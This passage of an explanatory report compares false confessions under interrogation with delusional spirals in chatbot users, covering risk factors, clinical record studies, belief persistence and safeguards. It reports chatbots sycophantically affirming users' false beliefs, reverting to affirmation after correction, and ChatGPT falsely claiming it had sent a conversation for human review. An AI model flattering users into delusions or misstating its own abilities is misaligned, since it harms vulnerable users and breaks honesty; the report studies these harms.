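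Memory distrust doesn't make people vulnerable to every kind of false memory. Dudek and Polczyk (2025), in *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, asked 279 people how confident they were that certain events had happened to them in childhood. The participants then imagined three of the events and rated their confidence again, since imagining an event tends to make people surer that it happened. Those who generally distrusted their memories were no more susceptible to this effect than the others. The researchers also tried to make half of the participants doubt their memories, but did not find the increase in susceptibility they had predicted. Researchers in an earlier experiment told students that their childhood memories were unusually poor, and got the same result.

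The two findings can both be true. People who distrust their memory have a reason to rely on someone else's account, but the imagination experiment gave participants no such account. If this explains the difference, memory distrust should matter more when a chatbot supplies the false details than when users make them up.

### Age, disability and illness

Kassin and colleagues describe several groups who seem more likely to confess falsely. The reasons differ by group, and some apply only to police questioning.

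| Risk factor | How it may lead to a false confession |
|---|---|
| Youth | Stronger focus on immediate rewards, weaker impulse control, poorer decisions under emotional pressure |
| Intellectual disability | Difficulty understanding rights, coping with the questions and making informed decisions |
| ADHD | Impulsive incriminating remarks; vague "don't know" answers that arouse suspicion |
| Autism | Difficulties with communication that make rights harder to understand |
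| Mental illness | Greater vulnerability to memory distrust during questioning |
| Trauma | Stress reactions that look like lying; less ability to cope with pressure; more suggestibility |
| Alcohol and drugs | Gaps in memory; intoxication or withdrawal while in custody |

The evidence is strongest for youth, because it includes experiments. In a version of the computer-crash task, participants aged 12 to 13 and 15 to 16 were more likely to sign a false confession than those aged 18 to 26, especially when the experimenter presented false evidence. By about 15 or 16, adolescents can do as well as adults on simple tasks in a calm setting, but they do worse when they are upset or excited or when a persuasive adult is involved. In a survey of 2,726 pupils whom the police had questioned in seven European countries, 13.8% said they had confessed falsely. Some young people confess falsely to protect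 a friend, so not all of these cases involve persuasion.

The evidence on intellectual disability and mental illness comes mainly from archives, where people with these conditions appear more often than expected. This could be partly because the police question them more often or because their confessions are easier to disprove. Individual cases show more clearly how severe the vulnerability can be. David MacKenzie confessed to murdering two elderly women and then to other crimes he could not have committed, including a murder that examiners had invented to test him. An appeal court overturned his convictions for killing the two women.

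These traits also feature prominently in British appeal judgments. Of 34 wrongful convictions that rested mainly on confessions, 24 primarily involved the suspect's psychological vulnerability, and high suggestibility or compliance was the most important factor in about four-fifths of those. But these figures reflect the arguments that persuaded the courts, and a suspect with ordinary scores on these traits who broke down would have had a harder case to make.

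The proposed reasons why autism and ADHD make people more vulnerable to false confession have no obvious equivalent in chatbot use, because a chatbot doesn't read people their rights or suspect them of lying. The attraction of immediate rewards does have an equivalent, since a chatbot can praise a 14-year-old within seconds at any time of day. Drugs could also matter in both settings. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, clinicians concluded that the chatbot had influenced the patient's behavior and engagement with treatment but was not the primary cause of the psychosis.

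### Nothing to fear

Innocence can be a risk factor. In a 2004 experiment by Saul Kassin and Rebecca Norwick, participants either committed a mock crime or did something innocent, and then faced an interrogator. Of the innocent participants, 81% gave up their rights to silence and a lawyer, compared with 36% of the guilty. The innocent were more willing to waive their rights even when the interrogator seemed hostile and closed-minded. Most said they did so because they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide.

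In other experiments, innocent people showed weaker physical stress reactions than guilty people when an experimenter first accused them of cheating. They apparently assume that the truth will come out, which can also make it easier to give in later. Jeffrey Deskovic, who spent 16 years in prison for a rape and murder he didn't commit, said afterward that he had told the police what they wanted to hear and thought "it was all going to be O.K. in the end."

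This effect does not require a suggestible personality, a disability or an illness. The people best placed to expose the questioner's mistake see no need for a lawyer, which makes the mistake less likely to be exposed. A chatbot user may feel similarly safe because he is only exploring an idea and believes he would notice if it stopped making sense. But feeling safe in this way differs from believing that innocence will protect you, and the rights-waiver experiment provides no evidence about chatbots.

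### What hospital records show

Doctors have better information about psychosis than about personality in chatbot users. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that they classified 28 patients, about one in 7,700, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use.

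In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the study, the researchers searched the notes for words such as "ChatGPT", kept the patients whose main diagnosis involved psychosis, and had three people read the notes. Besides the 28 cases, they found 17 patients whose use of AI seemed neutral and 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot conversations.

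Of the patients with chatbot-linked psychosis, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. In 64% of the chatbot-linked cases, the chatbot seemed to have worsened existing symptoms, and it rarely seemed to have triggered new ones. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages of psychosis are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about the strange things they are experiencing.

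Clinicians may ask new patients about their daily lives in more detail than they ask patients they have treated for years. This would make them more likely to find out about new patients' chatbot use, which could explain some of the difference. The ratings of the chatbot's contribution also relied on a system that nobody had validated clinically and on notes written for other purposes.

A Danish study found similar numbers. Researchers searched the records of 53,974 psychiatric patients in one region. According to Aarhus University's announcement of the results, *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them. Eleven of these cases involved delusions, or about one in every 4,900 patients studied. The others included suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. The median age of the 38 was 28, compared with 27 for all the patients, so the harm was not obviously concentrated among the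 young. Another 32 patients appeared to use chatbots constructively, such as for companionship or to learn about their illness.

Neither study can show how common these delusions are among chatbot users. The denominators include many patients who never used a chatbot, so the percentages underestimate the risk to users. The studies also miss cases that clinicians didn't ask about or record. But psychiatric patients are more likely than other people to become psychotic, so applying their rate to all chatbot users could overstate the risk. It is unclear whether these errors together make the estimate too high or too low.

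### Patients without a history of psychosis

Some published cases involve people with no history of psychosis. *You're Not Crazy* describes one such case, a 26-year-old woman who did have a history of depression, anxiety and ADHD. According to The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*, doctors hospitalized her twice after she became convinced that ChatGPT was letting her speak with her dead brother.

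*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to a London emergency department because she had delusions and hallucinations. Her parents found thousands of messages going back three months, in which a chatbot had told her that a romantic interest returned her feelings and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, confusion and total insomnia, so doctors had to consider a physical illness. The chat log alone isn't enough to establish what made her ill.

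In other cases the illness clearly came before the heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with a history of social anxiety who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. His parents first reported that he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot after six weeks of treatment, when he had improved little. The chatbot may have interfered with his recovery, but it doesn't appear to have started the delusion.

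Clinicians' counts have the same ambiguity. In *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health), a forensic psychiatrist says chatbots intensified delusions in two of about 30 people she evaluated for violent felony charges in a year. A Vanderbilt psychologist counted seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI, including some with no history of mental illness. Some of those seven may also be among the 28 in the hospital's records.

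Having no psychiatric history is weaker evidence of low vulnerability than it seems, because nobody who develops a psychotic illness has a history of psychosis before their first episode. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* calls the question of whether the chatbot conversations or the symptoms come first a "chicken and egg" problem.

### Loneliness, trust and heavy use

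Lonely people who become attached to a chatbot are plausibly more at risk, but the four-week trial of ChatGPT can't confirm this because the researchers didn't measure false beliefs. The logs cover only 19 users, too few to show much about what kind of person is vulnerable.

Trust in AI is a better-supported predictor of belief change, at least when a chatbot argues against a conspiracy theory. The effect was stronger on people who trusted AI, which is consistent with Raghip's test scores being lower when he distrusted the examiner. Trust might have a different effect when the chatbot promotes a false belief.

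Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities and habits combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and errors to produce delusions. This mechanism is plausible, but they present it as provisional. To test it, researchers would have to measure loneliness, attachment and psychosis risk before people start using a chatbot heavily. If they measured these only after a crisis, they couldn't tell whether loneliness led to the belief or the belief drove other people away.

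### Can it happen to anyone?

There is good evidence that interrogations and long chatbot conversations can influence ordinary people, and writers on both subjects sometimes say that anyone could be affected. Rassin and Israëls (2014) point out in *False Confessions in the Lab* that innocent, well-educated participants often confess in experiments. In the original computer-crash study, all the fast typists accused by a false witness confessed, so differences in personality couldn't predict who would. But these results don't show that all of these participants could have come to believe they had killed someone, or that a chatbot could persuade all of them that it was a god.

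Even if some people are at much higher risk than others, most cases can still occur in people who seemed to be at low risk. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of a million chatbot users have a hidden vulnerability, and that 20 in every 10,000 of them become deluded, compared with one in 10,000 of everyone else. The vulnerable group would produce 20 cases and the rest 99. More than four-fifths of the cases would be people without the vulnerability, even though having it makes a person 20 times as likely to become deluded. A list of cases with no psychiatric history therefore doesn't prove that everyone runs the same risk.

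It is therefore reasonable to warn that "anyone" can become deluded, so that people don't assume they are immune. But the word is misleading as a description of the risk, because it suggests that a well-rested adult with skeptical friends is about as likely to become deluded as a teenager in the early stages of psychosis.

### Which traits should carry over to chatbots

A high Yield score should matter in both settings, because a person can accept a false premise without being afraid. The robbery experiment in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* was quite similar to the first half of the suggestibility test, since both used leading questions. When participants said they were unsure, the chatbot still tried to persuade them of details such as a robber's tattoo. People with high Yield scores would presumably have accepted more of these false details.

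Researchers could easily check this by giving participants the suggestibility test before they talked to the chatbot. If anyone has given chatbot users the suggestibility, compliance or memory-distrust scales, the results are not widely known. The prediction that these traits carry over therefore rests on the similarity of the tasks.

Users who distrust their memory should be more vulnerable when a chatbot makes claims about the past, such as what they told it last month or how a relative treated them as children. It is less clear that they would be more likely to believe a theory of physics. A questionnaire about how much people trust their own judgment might predict cases like Brooks's better than one about memory.

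Shift and fear of authority should matter less. A chatbot seldom tells users that they have made several mistakes and must try harder, and people in Bain and Baxter's study had lower Shift scores with a friendly interviewer than with an abrupt one. Compliance may still matter somewhat, because a user who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may not want to contradict it. But the compliant people in the Italian study did not remember more false details a week later, so going along with a chatbot may do little to change what someone believes.

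Vulnerability to psychosis probably matters more with chatbots than in interrogation. Most of the Vanderbilt patients already had symptoms that the chatbot seemed to make worse, whereas a suspect can lose confidence in his memory without being ill. A suggestibility test might not identify these users in advance, because it measures how people respond to a questioner's suggestions, and many of these users raised the first strange idea themselves.

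## How long the false belief lasts, and what ends or prevents it

Most suspects who come to doubt their innocence trust their own memories again within hours of the questioning, and Brooks stopped believing in his formula after about three weeks. But a few people have kept a false belief about themselves for decades. The reasons some beliefs last help show which safeguards are likely to work.

### Hours or decades

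Richard Ofshe and Richard Leo hold that ordinary interrogation changes beliefs only temporarily. In *The Decision to Confess Falsely* (1997), they describe questioning as a way of controlling which choices a suspect considers and how he sees his immediate situation. If his belief depends on that situation, it should fade once he leaves.

Their cases would tend to support this view even if it were wrong. They drew on more than 125 disputed interrogations that Ofshe had evaluated between 1987 and 1997, and an interrogation usually becomes disputed because the suspect takes back what he said. An innocent man who kept believing he was guilty would have no reason to do that, so he would seldom appear among these cases.

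Gudjonsson largely agrees with them about ordinary cases, but the internalized confessions he documented in Iceland lasted from a month to several years. Kassin and colleagues cite an even longer-lasting example, the Beatrice Six. In 1985 someone raped and murdered Helen Wilson, a 68-year-old widow in Beatrice, Nebraska. The police later accused six people, and a police psychologist suggested that suspects had repressed their memories. Five of the six entered pleas instead of going to trial.

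One of the Beatrice Six, Ada JoAnn Taylor, confessed in 1989 and believed for two decades that she was guilty. According to The New Yorker's *Remembering the Murder You Didn't Commit*, she served more than 19 years before her pardon. When she is tense, she still thinks she can feel the fabric of the pillow she imagines using to suffocate Wilson. In WVTF's 2017 radio interview *After DNA Exoneration, The Beatrice Six Share False Memories Of Murder*, the presenter says Taylor is not the only one of the six who can still recall the night. Kassin and colleagues count two who kept vivid "memories" of the crime after DNA evidence had cleared them.

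Taylor's belief may have lasted because so little contradicted it. She could explain why she hadn't remembered at first, her codefendants' pleas seemed to confirm the story, and she had few reasons to question it in prison. If nobody had tested the DNA, she might still believe it, and no researcher would have counted her as a false confessor. Lasting false beliefs could therefore be more common than the known cases suggest, although nobody can say by how much.

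### Removing an implanted memory

Experimenters can implant a mild false memory and then try to remove it, though they can't convince someone that they were involved in a murder and wait 20 years. Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021) did this with 52 people in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*. With help from the participants' parents, the researchers mixed two invented childhood events with two real ones. The invented events were unpleasant but plausible, such as getting lost or being in a car accident, according to the University of Portsmouth's announcement (2021).

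Interviewers asked each participant about all four events on three occasions. In the mild version, the interviewers were friendly and said the parents had supplied the events. In the strong version, they also had participants picture the scene, encouraged any details that emerged and urged participants to try harder. By the third interview, the rate of false memories was 27% with mild suggestion and 56% with strong.

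The researchers then used two techniques to undo the memories. They reminded participants that a memory can come from a photograph or a family story, and asked them where their memory of each event came from. A new interviewer also explained that being asked repeatedly to remember something can create a false memory. The rates fell to about 15% and 25%, close to their levels at the first interview, and memories of the real events were much less affected. A year later, after the participants had learned the truth, the rate was 5%.

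Belief was harder to remove than memory. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unringing the bell* that right after the two techniques, about 60% of the people in the strong version still believed the invented event had happened. This is understandable because the techniques gave them reasons to doubt their memories but no reason to think their parents were wrong.

Greene and colleagues persuaded people that they had been lost in a shopping center at age five, then told them that the researchers had made the story up. Of the 123 participants, 118 answered the questions immediately after this explanation and 101 answered them again three days later.

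| | Before the explanation | Right after | Three days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered the event | 14% | 11% | 6% |
| Believed it without remembering it | 52% | 3% | 6% |
| Neither | 34% | 86% | 88% |

Nearly all of the people who had believed the story without remembering the event gave up the belief at once, while memories faded more slowly. Right after the explanation, 13 people still remembered the event, but nine of them no longer believed it had happened. The psychologist Jean Piaget had a similar memory of a kidnapping attempt that his nanny had invented, and it stayed vivid after he learned the truth. Taylor's sensation of the pillow may now be a memory of this kind.

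Every group in the experiment got the explanation, so some of the memories might have faded without it. About 17% of those who answered the later survey also said they had probably or definitely just gone along with the interviewer. Still, the sudden fall in belief suggests that learning exactly where a false story came from helps people stop believing it.

General advice about memory doesn't always prevent false beliefs. In *Trained but still tricked* (2025), 294 people answered questions about whether certain childhood events had happened to them. The researchers later told each person that he or she had confirmed five events, including one that the person had not confirmed. After a second session, half received training similar to Oeberst's, and then everyone went through the procedure again. False beliefs were about as common with the training (20.4%) as without it (22.3%), and false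 memories were no rarer with it.

These participants thought the false event had come from their own earlier answers, so a warning about outside sources gave them little reason to doubt it. Many chatbot users are in a similar position because they supplied the first version of the idea. A man who thinks he discovered a formula himself may agree that chatbots make things up but not connect this with his formula. Showing him that ChatGPT had invented a particular test result would probably help more.

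### How users come out of a spiral

People who have been through spirals describe several ways out. Brooks consulted a second chatbot that had not been part of the earlier conversation. Tan's roommate and a friend persuaded him to go to the hospital. One person quoted in *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) recalls, "I started to do things that have nothing to do with technology."

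It is hard to tell which of these things ends the belief, because a hospital stay can bring sleep, medication, other people and time away from the chatbot all at once. Tan had hardly slept before his breakdown, so sleep may have helped him a great deal, but he also had people around him who didn't share his theory. A short break is not always enough, since Brooks and Tan both took many while they still believed.

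Other people can't always talk a user out of a false belief either. Yang and colleagues found that some users had rejected the concerns of people around them, including their families. Brooks may have listened to Gemini because he had chosen to ask it, or because it could discuss the mathematics. A worried relative who says only that the theory sounds crazy gives the user no way to test it.

Some beliefs also lead to predictions that can fail. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes a ChatGPT user whose promised partner never arrived. That prediction failed more clearly than a theory of physics will if its inventor never has to calculate anything, although people can explain away a missed meeting too.

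Yang and colleagues based their findings on interviews with nine people they recruited from an online community for people who have experienced spirals. By April 2026 the study had 15 participants. People who still believe that their chatbot is a prophet have little reason to join such a community, so the interviews can't show how often users recover. Some recoveries don't last. Doctors twice hospitalized the woman who thought she was speaking with her dead brother.

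No published study appears to have followed a large group of these chatbot users for a year or more. Researchers therefore have better follow-up data on false memories, such as a trip to a shopping center that never happened, than on the beliefs that worry psychiatrists.

People who come out of a spiral don't necessarily give up chatbots. One person Yang and colleagues interviewed said, "I won't stop using chatbots, because I'm too productive with them." Another comment describes asking the chatbot to help analyze the spiral. This could be useful if the chatbot gave an honest account, but it would also mean relying on the chatbot to assess its own earlier claims.

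### Limits on time

In 1972, police in London manipulated three innocent boys aged 14 to 18 into confessing to setting fire to a building, and two of them into confessing to the murder of Maxwell Confait, who lived there. As Gudjonsson recounts, the case led to a Royal Commission and then to new rules for questioning suspects in England and Wales, which took effect in January 1986. The rules covered the length of interviews, breaks, recording, free legal advice and support for vulnerable suspects.

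Kassin and colleagues also want the United States to limit the length of detention and interrogation. The closest chatbot equivalents are break reminders and limits on session length. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to software and should take a break. New York requires companion chatbots to remind users every three hours that they aren't communicating with a human, but it doesn't require a reminder to take a break.

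Reminders are a much weaker measure than a limit on questioning. With one every three hours, Brooks would have seen about a hundred over his 300 hours, and he could have dismissed each with a click. A user who takes a break can also return to the same conversation, with all its earlier praise still in the context. No published experiment appears to have tested whether reminders or session limits prevent false beliefs.

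A limit would also help less if chatbots stayed careful for longer. In the DelusionEval tests, longer conversations made harmful replies more likely. But in a study reported by 404 Media, the safer models became more cautious as delusional conversations went on. The newest GPT model and Claude did best, and Grok and Gemini did worst. This suggests that developers can prevent at least some of the deterioration, which would be better than interrupting a bad conversation every three hours.

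### False evidence and open questions

Kassin and colleagues recommend banning false evidence ploys, which American police can still legally use on most adults. A detective can obey such a ban because he knows when he is lying. But a chatbot can produce a false statement without anyone having decided to deceive, so the equivalent safeguard for chatbots has to be a check on accuracy.

The best test of such a check comes from the conspiracy-theory experiments, in which instructing GPT-4o to be truthful reduced its effect by about two-thirds when it promoted a theory. Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections reversed the increase in belief that the chatbot had caused. Both results are encouraging, but the participants had talked to the chatbot only briefly and had not spent months building their lives around the theory.

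Many chatbots can now search the web or run calculations, so they can check what they write. The California and New York laws don't require them to check. A check also has to work every time the user asks, because one answer that supports the false belief may be enough for someone who wants to believe it.

*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a test of seven models. When users kept repeating a false claim, the models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, and some switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it. If each reply were independent, a user who asked the worst model 20 times would have about a 93% chance of hearing at least once that the claim was true, compared with under 2% for the best model. These figures are rough because real replies depend on one another, but they show why a low error rate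 in a single answer isn't very reassuring over a long conversation.

Information-gathering interviews go further than a ban on lying, because the questioner asks open questions and doesn't start from a conclusion. They produced fewer false confessions than accusatory methods in the pooled experiments. Wicklander-Zulawski, a large American interrogation training firm, stopped teaching the Reid technique in 2017, citing the risk of false confessions.

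A chatbot could ask a user what result would show that his formula was wrong, instead of calling it a breakthrough. OpenAI took a partial step in this direction in 2025, when it said that ChatGPT should help people think through important personal decisions by asking questions rather than giving them an answer. But an open question such as "What else has the machine told you?" can encourage someone who believes in an awakened machine to add to the story. A useful question would have to point the user to evidence that could count against the idea. It is unclear whether such questions work with people whose beliefs are already firm.

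### Another person, and a record

The English rules give young and mentally vulnerable suspects an "appropriate adult" to support them during questioning. Kassin and colleagues want American police to provide one where needed, along with a defense lawyer. Having the adult there should make the suspect less isolated and give him someone who can object.

Having someone there is not enough if that person does nothing. When the police questioned Stephen Miller in 1988, the new rules were in force and a solicitor sat in on much of the questioning. The Court of Appeal later criticized the solicitor for being passive. Similarly, Tan's friends were supportive but knew too little about his project to object to it.

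The chatbot counterpart is a trusted contact, a friend or relative whom the service can alert. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify parents if the system detects signs of acute distress in a teenager. This kind of alert might help a frightened user, but not one who is delighted because he believes he has solved physics, since he shows no distress. Jared Moore, who led the chat-log study, says in an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that chatbots have no way to slow a spiraling conversation or direct an unstable person toward help.

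An alert could also do harm. A user who thinks people are plotting against him may feel betrayed if the chatbot contacts his brother, and may move to a service that doesn't send alerts. Asking users to name a contact before anything goes wrong would reduce this problem, because they would have chosen the person themselves. Nobody has publicly tested whether alerting these contacts shortens spirals.

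A chatbot that falsely claims to have alerted someone is worse than one that alerts no one, because the user may stop looking for help elsewhere. ChatGPT told Brooks that it had sent his conversation for human review, which it couldn't do. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in April 2025 and had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of what they can do and testing whether they describe their abilities honestly.

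Recording is the most widely adopted interrogation reform. About 30 American states require police to video-record custodial interrogations for at least some crimes. Kassin and colleagues want police to record every interview in full, with a camera angle that favors neither side. The officers shouted at Miller even though the interrogation was taped, but other people could hear the shouting on the tapes afterward.

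Chatbot conversations already come with a written record that users can usually reread or export, but few other people see it. If Brooks had shown his to friends, they could have noticed in a few minutes that ChatGPT had assured him more than fifty times that his discovery was real.

Software could do some of this reading. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This suggests a company could detect such a conversation while it was still going on, though the flags don't show how many harmless conversations the same tools would interrupt. Constant monitoring would also give companies access to some very private thoughts, which makes it harder to justify than a camera in a police interrogation room.

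### A correction that wears off

If a company detects a spiral, it could instruct the chatbot to correct itself. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tested this in November 2026 on models including Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Qwen, using simulated users who made delusional claims.

Luthra tried three kinds of correction during the conversations: telling the model at the fourth turn to be honest, telling it that its replies had made the user more confident, and having it assess its own behavior. After each kind, models explicitly disagreed with the user. But when the simulated user returned to the original subject, they drifted back to affirming the claims within a few turns.

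The same models could criticize these claims correctly outside the conversation, so they had the necessary knowledge. Saying that the user was a senior expert had no clear effect, and neither did removing the emotional content. Luthra suspects that a brief correction can't outweigh all the earlier replies in which the model agreed, but did not test this. This explanation fits the estimate by Mehta and colleagues that the chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence on what it wrote next.

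The study is small. Luthra ran most of the corrections on a single model, and the models themselves produced the ratings in the self-assessments. The summary also names Haiku 5.5 among the models tested but Haiku 4.5 among those that drifted back, so it is unclear which version drifted back. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show whether a few turns of honest disagreement would make a real person stop and think.

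If the result holds up, it suggests a fairly cheap safeguard. The company could give the user's main claim, without the rest of the conversation, to a fresh copy of the model and show the user the answer. Brooks did something like this when he took his theory to Gemini, and Oeberst and colleagues also used a new interviewer for their second technique. The difficult part would be stating the claim fairly, because a summary written by the original chatbot might keep its enthusiastic tone.

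### Why blunt contradiction may fail

A chatbot that simply told users they were deluded would avoid affirming their beliefs but might not change their minds. Some of the people Yang and colleagues interviewed had already heard objections from their families and dismissed them. A user who dislikes a blunt reply can request another one, edit his message or switch to a more agreeable chatbot. Suspects in custody don't have these options, which is one reason contradiction has more force in an interrogation.

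People can also fit contradiction into the false belief. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) observes that users often develop delusions about the AI itself. If ChatGPT's replies suddenly turned skeptical, someone who believes that a conscious being is trapped inside it could take the change as proof that OpenAI had silenced that being. A correction from a person they trust may be harder to explain away.

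This is not a reason for chatbots to avoid disagreement. In the conspiracy-theory experiments, people changed their minds considerably when a chatbot argued against their beliefs with specific evidence. But most participants were presumably not delusional or in distress, and nobody appears to have compared blunt and gentle corrections in people in the middle of a spiral. Mental health experts interviewed by 404 Media recommend approaching such people with compassion.

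Distress makes a good reply harder to write. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier safety tests mostly measured general therapeutic quality or whether a model could recognize a crisis in a single message. Suppose a user writes that he hasn't slept for three nights because the government is listening through his phone. A reply that only disputes the surveillance ignores his lack of sleep, while one that only comforts him may seem to confirm that someone is listening. The chatbot could take his fear and exhaustion seriously, say that it has no evidence of surveillance, and urge him to call someone he trusts. It would then have to keep to that position when he raised the subject again.
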